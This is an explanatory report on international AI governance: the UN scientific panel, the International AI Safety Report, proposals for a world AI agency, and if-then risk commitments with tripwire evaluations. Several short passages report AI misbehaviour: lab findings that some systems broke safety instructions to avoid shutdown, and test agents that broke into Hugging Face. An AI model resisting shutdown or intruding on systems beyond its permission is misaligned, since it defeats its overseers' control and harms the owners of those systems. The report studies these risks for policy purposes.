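Suleyman and colleagues borrowed the IPCC's division of labor, in which scientists describe a problem and governments decide what to do about it, but they dropped its intergovernmental structure. Their principle of "minimizing entanglement with politics" would have spared the panel long fights over wording, but it would also have given governments less reason to feel bound by the findings.

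### Why the 2024 paper wanted two reports

By the summer of 2024, Britain was leading work on an international report on the risks of advanced AI, and UN members were negotiating over a scientific panel. In July, Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative gathered experts to discuss how such efforts should fit together. Pouget, Dennis and 22 co-authors, including Scott Singer, wrote a paper based on that discussion and noted that not all of them agreed with every point.

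They argued that no single body could give governments everything they wanted from an assessment. A report that covered only the dangers of the most advanced systems would frustrate the many countries that worry more about missing out on AI's benefits, among them France and China. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to quarrel about, and countries such as Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

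Independence conflicts with legitimacy in a similar way. Suppose a group of scientists wants to write that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. Working alone, they could publish within weeks, but governments that had no part in the work could ignore them. If governments had to approve the sentence, they would be more likely to act on it, but developers might have released two more generations of models by the time they agreed.

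Choosing evidence is also difficult for an AI panel. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed research, but important AI research often appears without peer review because the field moves fast. Companies hold much of the most current information and might share only what suits them. A panel that wants up-to-date evidence therefore has to vet its sources itself, in many languages and formats.

Pouget and colleagues recommended dividing the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with member states closely involved in the drafting. They considered three existing bodies as models:

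- The IPCC was their preferred model, though they warned that it might be too ambitious, because later bodies had failed to gain the same traction and the IPCC itself was becoming more politicized.
- The UN-linked platform on biodiversity, known as IPBES, lets governments help set the scope and approve the summary in less detail. It also accepts government reports and indigenous knowledge as evidence. A 2019 review suggested it needed to do more to influence policy.
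- The UN's committee on atomic radiation lets governments supply data and review drafts but not approve them. The paper considered this a poor fit for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

Independent scientists would write the other report at least once a year. It would cover only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would have little say beyond steps such as endorsing the questions. It would continue the British report under a permanent international host. The paper rated three candidate hosts. In the table, "robust" means that disputes among a host's members or funders would not distort its work.

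| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Each candidate had a serious weakness. The safety institutes belonged to a small group of friendly countries, and when the paper appeared, six months before CnAISDA's launch, it was unclear whether China would found one. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, had long experience with yearly expert reports but was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organizations from around the world, depended on funding for individual projects and might have had less leverage with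 companies than a government body. The paper presents these ratings only as a starting point.

To coordinate the two reports, the UN could formally request the independent one as an input, and the two teams could share advisers and staff. Pouget and colleagues warned against tying them too closely, since a delay in the UN talks could then hold up the scientists. They said less about what would happen if the reports disagreed, in which case a government could quote whichever one suited it and the shared picture of the facts would be lost. If only one process were possible, they thought a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most viable.

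### The International AI Safety Report

The British-led effort has continued as the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the October 2023 warning about human extinction with Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, has chaired it from the start. His team presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024 and the first full edition in early 2025.

Pouget and colleagues thought the interim version was the most important step so far toward a global understanding of the risks, but they listed its limits. It used no confidential data and covered only general-purpose AI and only its dangers. The Irish representative dissented in writing, calling its tone "excessively negative." Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government alone had set the procedures.

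The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026), came out on February 3, 2026, two weeks before an AI summit in India. According to the report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The contributors include Singer and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, both co-authors of the Carnegie paper.

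This is close to the independent report that the paper recommended, except that Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the secretariat. Pouget and colleagues had suggested keeping that arrangement only until a permanent host was ready. It has worked well enough to produce two editions and two interim updates, but the project depends heavily on one government's willingness to keep supporting it.

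China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had backed the first, did not. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The US government has not said whether it objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it did that January with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

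### How the UN set up its panel

The UN's panel began as one of the final recommendations of an advisory body on AI that Secretary-General António Guterres created in 2023. Member states accepted the proposal in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiation over the details. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* calls that negotiation "arduous."

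On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, based on existing research, and may add shorter topical briefs. It may not deal with military AI.

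Governments disagreed most about their own role in the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence it. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text that does not explain how the panel should make its rules. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides such matters.

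More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed all 40 on February 12, 2026. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. It first met on March 3 and gathered in person in Madrid in April.

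### The American objection

The United States asked for a vote on the appointments, although no country had asked for one on the resolution in 2025. Its representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence," according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

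The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine did so because it believed the Russian nominee had close ties to a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, along with Russia and China. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

The American objection is wrong about the panel's legal powers, because the panel cannot regulate anything. But governments created it to inform later talks on how to govern AI, and a government that wants no UN role in those talks has reason to oppose the panel. The objection may also matter more than the vote of 117 to 2 suggests. American companies build many of the most capable models, and the United States accounts for 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's own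 report. Washington could make it much harder for the panel to get information that developers have not published.

A different design probably wouldn't have satisfied the United States. The International AI Safety Report is not a UN project and gives governments no control over the text, yet it lost American support in the same month. An IPCC-style panel might have made the findings easier for American officials to accept, because they could have approved or weakened every line of a summary. But they objected to the UN's involvement itself, and such a panel would have involved the UN's member states even more.

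### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on July 1, four months after its first meeting. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions, but the evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

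The panel found that AI agents were rapidly becoming able to carry out longer software tasks, and that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It concluded that there are not yet reliable ways to keep control over highly autonomous systems. In the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio went slightly further, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm."

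Much of the report is about inequality. AI works far worse in most languages than in English, which can be dangerous in medicine. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides." Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models themselves.

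The panel also said it could not establish whether AI's effect on individual tasks would make whole economies more productive, or how far AI raises the risk that someone deliberately starts a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instruments but found little evidence on whether they work.

The panel may not prescribe policy, so its members have to be careful when they write about institutions. They nonetheless called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. From a UN panel, this is close to a recommendation, and American officials could cite it as evidence for their objection.

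### How the results compare with the proposals

The table compares the two Carnegie designs with the two assessments that now exist. It lists both sets of rules where the 2024 paper proposed different ones for its two reports.

| Feature | 2023 proposal | 2024 paper | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety and security | UN report: wide range of risks and benefits; separate report: risks of advanced AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |
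| Authors | Experts from around the world | UN report: scientists with governments; separate report: independent academics | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 experts, at most two per nationality |
| Role of governments | As small as possible | UN report: help write it; separate report: at most endorse the questions | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
| Frequency | Regular | UN report: every few years; separate report: at least yearly | About yearly, with interim updates | Yearly, with shorter briefs |
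| Company data | Companies share it, with protection for their secrets | Trusted intermediaries pass it on | Published research | Existing research |
| Home and money | New body with stable funding | UN, and a permanent host for the separate report | Secretariat in a British government institute | UN, with existing resources and voluntary donations |

The general arrangement, a broad UN report and a narrower, more technical one outside the UN, matches the 2024 paper. So far the two are coordinated mostly through Bengio, who leads both, though the UN panel also cites the safety report as a source. Pouget and colleagues had expected some scientists to work on both reports, and observed that a good outside report can influence the UN without any formal agreement. Their example was the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change that the UN drew on after 2006.

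The UN panel departs from the paper's most important recommendation, which was that member states should help write the UN's report. Pouget and colleagues argued that negotiating the text would build support for the findings. They warned that a purely scientific UN process could dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Member states nevertheless chose something close to a purely scientific process. They appoint the scientists, but the resolution gives them no right to approve the text.

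The first half of the warning has not come true so far. The preliminary report puts catastrophic risk and loss of control near the front, so prominently that some critics complain. The second half is harder to judge after five months. A large majority voted for the panel's membership, but no government has had to accept any of the panel's text, and a government could easily praise the report and do nothing.

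The panel is closer to the 2023 proposal in its independence and lack of power than in its scope. Suleyman and colleagues wanted a narrow focus on safety and security, while the UN panel covers education, farming, children's rights and much else. The resolution also provides no way for companies to share confidential information. The panel may consult outside experts informally, but its job is to summarize existing research, so it depends heavily on what developers choose to publish.

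### Whether Carnegie influenced the UN

The UN's published accounts don't credit Carnegie. Minkara, writing for the UN's information center in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of a recommendation by Guterres's advisory body. The 2024 paper noted that the advisory body's interim report had already recommended something similar and that drafts of the Global Digital Compact included the panel, so the paper can't have been the source of the idea. It could have affected the later talks on the details, but the negotiators gave governments a different role from the one it recommended.

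The 2023 proposal came early enough to influence the advisory body, and could plausibly have done so through Bremmer, who signed the proposal and sat on the body. But he was one of nearly forty members, and the idea of an IPCC for AI was already familiar. Pouget and colleagues trace the same ambition back to the Global Partnership on AI, which they date to 2018. The panel the advisers recommended also lacked the proposal's most distinctive features, the narrow focus on safety and the protected exchange of company data.

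Two people who wrote the 2024 paper later contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Ng had helped write the report's interim version before the paper appeared. This shows that the same small group of specialists advises on such projects and then works on them, but not that Britain kept the report going because Carnegie suggested it.

### Too political or too slow

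The American complaint is that a UN panel is too political by nature. Other critics say the panel has not shown that it is independent enough. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give the amounts or conditions of their donations. The report also includes no declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea of one.

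The question is pressing because, according to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't prove that anyone altered a finding, and Tucker and colleagues say explicitly that they see no evidence of capture. But a panel that asks governments to trust its judgment needs to let outsiders check for conflicts of interest, and publishing the declarations would be a very small burden.

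The secretariat is another weak point. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments had been unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies support the panel, because UN bodies compete for influence over AI. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The staff who help with editing and drafting work for the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content, which offers some protection.

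Tucker and colleagues' most important criticism is that the panel's report doesn't show where scientists disagree. The panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as agreement, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and says only that no member has to endorse every point. Experts are so divided on AI risk that a government needs to know which conclusions nearly all of them share and which a large minority rejects. The critics also think the report relies too much on evidence from developers. One of their examples is weaker than they suggest, because the estimate of how fast the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing comes from METR, an evaluation group independent of the companies.

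Salvaggio (2026) makes a different criticism in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He argues that in trying to sound neutral, the panel defined AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it, and that this is itself a political choice. The definition does describe machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning developers. But as Salvaggio acknowledges, the report also blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, and a policymaker is more likely to use that finding than the definition.

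The panel could not satisfy all these critics at once. A plenary of governments would give it the agreed rules it lacks, but would also expose it to the political influence that rich countries and many scientists fear. Publishing disagreements and declarations of interest would avoid that problem, and the panel could do much of this without governments' permission. Britain had already urged the members in February to agree on how to handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish the procedures.

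The panel has so far worked much faster than the bodies it is modeled on. It held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day session in Madrid to finish its report in time for the Global Dialogue in July. This speed meant less outside scrutiny. IPCC drafts go through years of review, whereas the panel describes its report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts.

Even yearly reports may be too slow to keep up with AI. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report forecast that, if progress continued at the same pace, by 2030 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take engineers several days. In July, the UN panel wrote that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By December, the best models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The panel plans to publish briefs between its annual reports,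 but Oweke notes that these go through less scientific scrutiny, so the panel will have to give up some reliability for speed.

Frequent updates do not answer slower questions, such as whether AI policies are working. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the UN's advisory body, argues in the Global Observatory article that the panel should measure risks in a way it can repeat every year, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell. National institutes could report their own assessments to the UN, as countries do with epidemics. This would give the panel better data on individual countries, but the reports would vary in quality, and some governments would have an interest in understating their own risks.

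The panel may have little time to settle these matters. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. During its 82nd session, which opens that September, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate, although the members' terms run until February 2029.

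## The case against a single world AI agency

The UN's scientific panel can describe the dangers of AI, but it can't inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model. Leaders of OpenAI proposed an international agency with both powers in 2023, two years before governments created the panel. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's program on global institutions, thought such an agency was unlikely. Their Carnegie paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), predicted many overlapping bodies instead.

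### The proposal for an atomic-energy-style agency

The model for the proposed agency was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects their civilian facilities to check that they are not diverting material to weapons.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even a human-level system. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. It could find large projects by tracking computing power and electricity use. Weaker models would be exempt, and each country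 would still decide what an AI was allowed to say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea.

The main attraction of a single agency is that every leading developer would face the same rules. A company that delays a release for more testing falls behind rivals that don't, and a government that requires the testing may see companies move elsewhere. If one agency inspected every developer, companies and governments would be at less of a disadvantage for being cautious.

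### What a regime complex is

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, with none having authority over the rest. Klein and Patrick's main comparison is climate change.

No one is in charge of all the institutions involved when a developing country tries to reduce the warming caused by its refrigerators. The IPCC reviews the science on how much each gas contributes. The country reports its overall plans under the Paris Agreement, part of the UN's climate convention, but the rules on many coolant gases come from the Montreal Protocol, a separate treaty that governments wrote to protect the ozone layer. The country can apply for money from the Green Climate Fund or a development bank, and its mayors may be working with other cities through the C40 network.

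Klein and Patrick think such an arrangement suits AI for three reasons. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, and a different body can take each one. Governments can also choose each body's members to fit its problem, with every country in one forum and a few allies or some companies in another. And they can begin with voluntary agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

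Klein and Patrick also acknowledge two serious disadvantages. Without coordination, institutions can duplicate one another's work or leave gaps. And a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found its own, which political scientists call forum shopping. They cite internet security as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers badly fragmented the rules there.

The climate comparison is only modestly encouraging, because institutions meant to prevent a catastrophe must do more than survive. The climate arrangement survived many political quarrels, but global emissions kept rising for three decades after governments signed the climate convention in 1992.

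### Four functions and the bodies that might fill them

Klein and Patrick divide the work of governing AI into four functions. For each, they examine the institutions others had proposed as models and find that none can simply be copied.

| Function | Models from other fields | Main problems for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific understanding | IPCC; similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer | Reviews take years, and companies hold much of the information |
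| Setting standards | UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping | AI is used in every industry, and a treaty open to all countries is hard to negotiate |
| Sharing benefits | Gavi and the Global Fund, which finance vaccines and treatment; the nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology | Donors will want safeguards against misuse, but strict conditions may drive countries to another supplier |
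| Collective security | IAEA; groups that control weapons exports; financial and health warning systems | Software spreads easily, private companies lead development, and the major powers are competing |

The Carnegie researchers would rather teach existing agencies about AI than create one new agency to set every AI standard. The World Health Organization could write guidelines for medical AI, for example, and the International Civil Aviation Organization could write them for AI in aircraft. Democracies could also set stricter standards among themselves and later invite others to join.

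The best precedent for this in Carnegie's research is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich democracies created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It checks countries' laws and blacklists those that fall short. Private banks then do less business in blacklisted countries, so the blacklist hurts those countries even though no treaty backs it. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted the task force's standards. A similar body for AI could rate countries' rules and discourage companies from operating where the rules are weak. The risk is that China or Russia would respond by forming a group of their own.

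For security, Klein and Patrick expected governments to start with voluntary measures that reduce mistrust, such as codes of conduct and information exchanges. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, long before they agreed to limit their largest weapons. Klein and Patrick also suggested an early warning system for the most extreme AI risks, similar to the international effort to track asteroids. They thought a scientific body would come first and broad agreement on security would be hardest to reach.

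### How well the objections hold up

Klein and Patrick's first objection to an AI version of the IAEA is practical. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare material and a large program that even a government struggles to hide, while AI is a broad family of technologies that spreads easily. This is a strong objection to policing all AI, but OpenAI's founders proposed policing only the largest projects. These need huge numbers of advanced chips, which Klein and Patrick name as an exception. Inspectors could plausibly find a large data center, but they would have much more trouble once a developer had published a model for anyone to download, or if smaller projects learned to match the large ones.

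Carnegie researchers also point out that private companies lead AI development and have little financial reason to slow down. But governments already inspect private companies that make drugs or run nuclear plants, so this is an obstacle only if governments don't want to use their powers.

Politics is the more serious problem. Klein and Patrick say nuclear controls succeeded largely because Washington and Moscow each knew a war could destroy them both. In 2024 the United States and China had no comparable shared fear of AI and were racing to dominate it.

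The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly supports the case against a single world AI agency. The Soviet Union was a founding member in 1957, so even intense rivals can join a common agency. But the early IAEA had limited powers, and its inspectors gained broad access only after the nuclear nonproliferation treaty took effect in 1970. By then both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An AI agency founded today might likewise stay weak until the United States and China feared the same thing.

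An agency for frontier AI would need the consent of far fewer governments than a climate treaty does, because most of the leading developers are in two countries. That makes a deal simpler to negotiate, but it also gives each country a veto. If either refused to join, the agency would be unable to inspect that country's developers.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared the two approaches in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drawing on the history of other international institutions. They concluded that many of the trade-offs depend on how well governments design the central body, and they favored an adaptable, powerful institution with a manageable mandate. The mandate in OpenAI's proposal looks manageable, since it covers only the most capable systems. But governments would have to give up a good deal of control to make the agency powerful, and they resist doing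 so.

The two positions are also less opposed than they seem, because a regime complex could include a strong inspectorate for the largest AI projects alongside separate bodies for science, standards and aid. Klein and Patrick make a good case that one agency couldn't do everything, but their argument against a narrow agency rests mostly on the politics of the time.

### The summits and the Global Dialogue

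Since 2024, governments have added forums quickly. The best known are the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Their official subject changed as they moved, with Britain hosting an "AI Safety Summit," France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit." The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration in Paris in February 2025. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* describes the United States as accepting voluntary coordination, but not binding international limits, by the time of the New Delhi summit.

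The summits fit Klein and Patrick's account of flexible cooperation. They brought China and the United States together and produced company promises and an international safety report without a treaty. But each host could change the agenda, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the previous summit's promises were kept.

The UN's forum is only slightly more permanent. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel in August 2025. The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. A second session will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

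Joris de Mooij points out in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue is legitimate because every country can take part on equal terms, but that this breadth makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept. In the consultations, governments ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Protecting children from AI was among the easiest subjects for them to agree on.

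Many poorer governments reasonably care more about access to AI than about restraining companies in California. Still, the Dialogue has no power over those companies. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few developers and their home governments can slow the technology.

### Rival clubs

The warning about competing institutions has come true most clearly in the dispute between the United States and China. At a Security Council meeting in September 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. At the same meeting, a Chinese vice foreign minister called for urgent consensus on global governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security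 Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day.

China was already planning its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an infrastructure and skills project for developing countries, with no major Western democracy among the founders. It runs alongside the UN's work but is separate from it.

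WAICO therefore serves the function that Klein and Patrick called sharing benefits. They had expected China to offer AI to other countries with few conditions. It is unclear what WAICO will deliver. Experts at a July discussion summarized by Brookings noted that few African countries had joined and described WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy.

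The United States also has a club, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths among its partners. By the end of June 2026, 24 parties had signed its nonbinding declaration. The same experts questioned what Pax Silica offered without a public plan. Many members mainly wanted assurance that they would keep their access to the best American models.

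This is forum shopping much as Klein and Patrick described it. Washington objects to AI governance at the UN but organizes partners on its own terms, and Beijing praises the UN while building an institution in Shanghai. The two governments still agree on some things, however. On September 2, 2026, innovation ministers from the G20 major economies, including the United States and China, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies that favored innovation and worker training, which neither side had much reason to oppose. The two governments were also moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Both resemble the Cold War measures Klein and Patrick recommended.

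### How much the prediction proves

Klein and Patrick correctly predicted that no single agency would emerge and that a scientific body would come first. This was fairly safe to predict, because by March 2024 the G7, the OECD, UNESCO and the British summit had produced statements on AI, and the UN's own advisers already assumed there would be several institutions. Such institutions have multiplied, but this does not show that they work.

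They were too quick to write that the search for one central solution had "faded," because it returned in a different form in 2026. In July, Altman called for a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess risks and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI repeated the call for American leadership in September, two days before Altman spoke to the Security Council (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*).

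Altman's newer plan is closer to the Financial Action Task Force than to a UN agency, since it starts with a club and gives outsiders a reason to join. Such a club would be easier to found than a world agency because it would not need China's agreement at the start. But China has strong models of its own and gives many of them away, so a country that disliked the club's rules could use Chinese models instead.

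Even this plan needs American support, which is doubtful. In his UN speech that week, President Trump said the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. An executive order he signed in June asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. OpenAI's founders had imagined voluntary steps by companies first, then national rules, and then an international agency. The United States has reached the first stage and shows little interest in going further.

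Patrick returned to the subject on September 15, 2026, at an online event with his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer and Lucia Velasco of the Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab; Klein was not a speaker. The announcement, Carnegie Endowment's *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026), says the UN's ambitions "collide headlong" with the rivalry between the United States and China and with competition among private companies. Patrick and Klein had named both obstacles in 2024, but the announcement is more urgent in tone. In 2024 they called the existential risk from AI theoretical for the time being, while the announcement says that AI agents raise "even questions about the future of civilization." It lists the UN, major and middle powers, local governments and technology companies as possible sources of guardrails. That list fits a regime complex, but the announcement poses the matter as a question and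 doesn't give Patrick's own answer.

That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. None of the international bodies described here could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its records or suspend its tests. An agency like the one OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 could have done both, if the United States had agreed to give it access.

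## Risk thresholds and chip controls: two ways of framing frontier AI

No international agency can suspend a test or block a release, so AI developers are bound only by national laws and their own promises. Some Carnegie scholars have worked on those laws and promises because they think the most capable models could cause a catastrophe. Others write about the same models as a source of national power, studying who has the chips to build them, who can rent those chips, and what will happen to countries that depend on someone else's.

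### From a dangerous capability to a protection

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it further. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before becoming a visiting scholar at Carnegie, helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, the AI evaluation group. He spent a year privately encouraging companies to adopt it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) then explained the idea publicly. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind.

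People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment, because it would bring protections soon if a dangerous model appears next year and require only some tests if one never appears.

Karnofsky's main example is a chatbot that could replace an expert adviser for a person trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model reaches what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

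Nobody can run that experiment for real, so testers need a safe substitute. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that are as difficult as the hard parts of the real work but use harmless materials. Half have the model and the internet, and the others have only the internet. If six of the 20 with the model succeed and only one of the 20 without it does, the model has raised the success rate from 5 to 30 percent. The developer should then assume that the model is close to or past the tripwire.

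Such an experiment is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers instead asked their models questions about chemistry and biology. If a model did worse than people working without one, it was probably far from replacing an expert. A high score was harder to interpret, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a beginner through months of work. A model may also have memorized the answers, or it may do far better once someone finds the right prompt. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a buffer, so that the protections apply when a model comes near the tripwire.

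In this example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and a red team must have tried to get the advice and failed. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them, since anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A company that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky also saw a case for forbidding developers of such a model to publish its weights, but he thought this had to be weighed against the benefits of open models.

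Anthropic acted on a commitment of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. The buffer is meant for cases like this, in which Anthropic had not established that the model was past the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

### Six tripwires

Companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. In December 2024, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed criteria. The threat had to be plausible, the capability had to be one that might arrive fairly soon, and the protections had to be hard enough to need preparation. He also looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defenses after the first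 incidents.

Each tripwire also had to be precise enough to guide a "limit eval," the hardest test a developer could practically run. A model that fails easier tests is probably safe in that respect. If it passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the capability, so the developer should act as if the model has it.

| Tripwire: AI that can | Limit eval |
|---|---|
| Guide a nonexpert in making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Nonexperts use it on harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
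| Raise a moderately resourced state's weapons program to the level of the best experts in 2023 | People with some expertise use it on safe tasks that normally take a top expert |
| Raise such a state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Hackers about as skilled as such a state's own use it to attempt attacks worthy of the top services, on partners who have agreed to it |
| Find valuable new software flaws dramatically faster | Specialists measure how much it speeds up their own work |
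| Make professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Campaign experts try to beat the cost per vote of older methods in randomized trials |
| Do the work of a leading AI company's research teams at similar cost, or sharply speed up AI progress | It attempts tasks from real research jobs, while developers watch for faster progress |

Karnofsky admits that the evidence behind these six varies in strength. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so a weapon that caused a pandemic would easily meet his criteria. The case on hacking is weaker because NotPetya, one of the worst cyberattacks on record, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, and better AI also helps defenders. He could not put a figure on the harm from manipulating an election.

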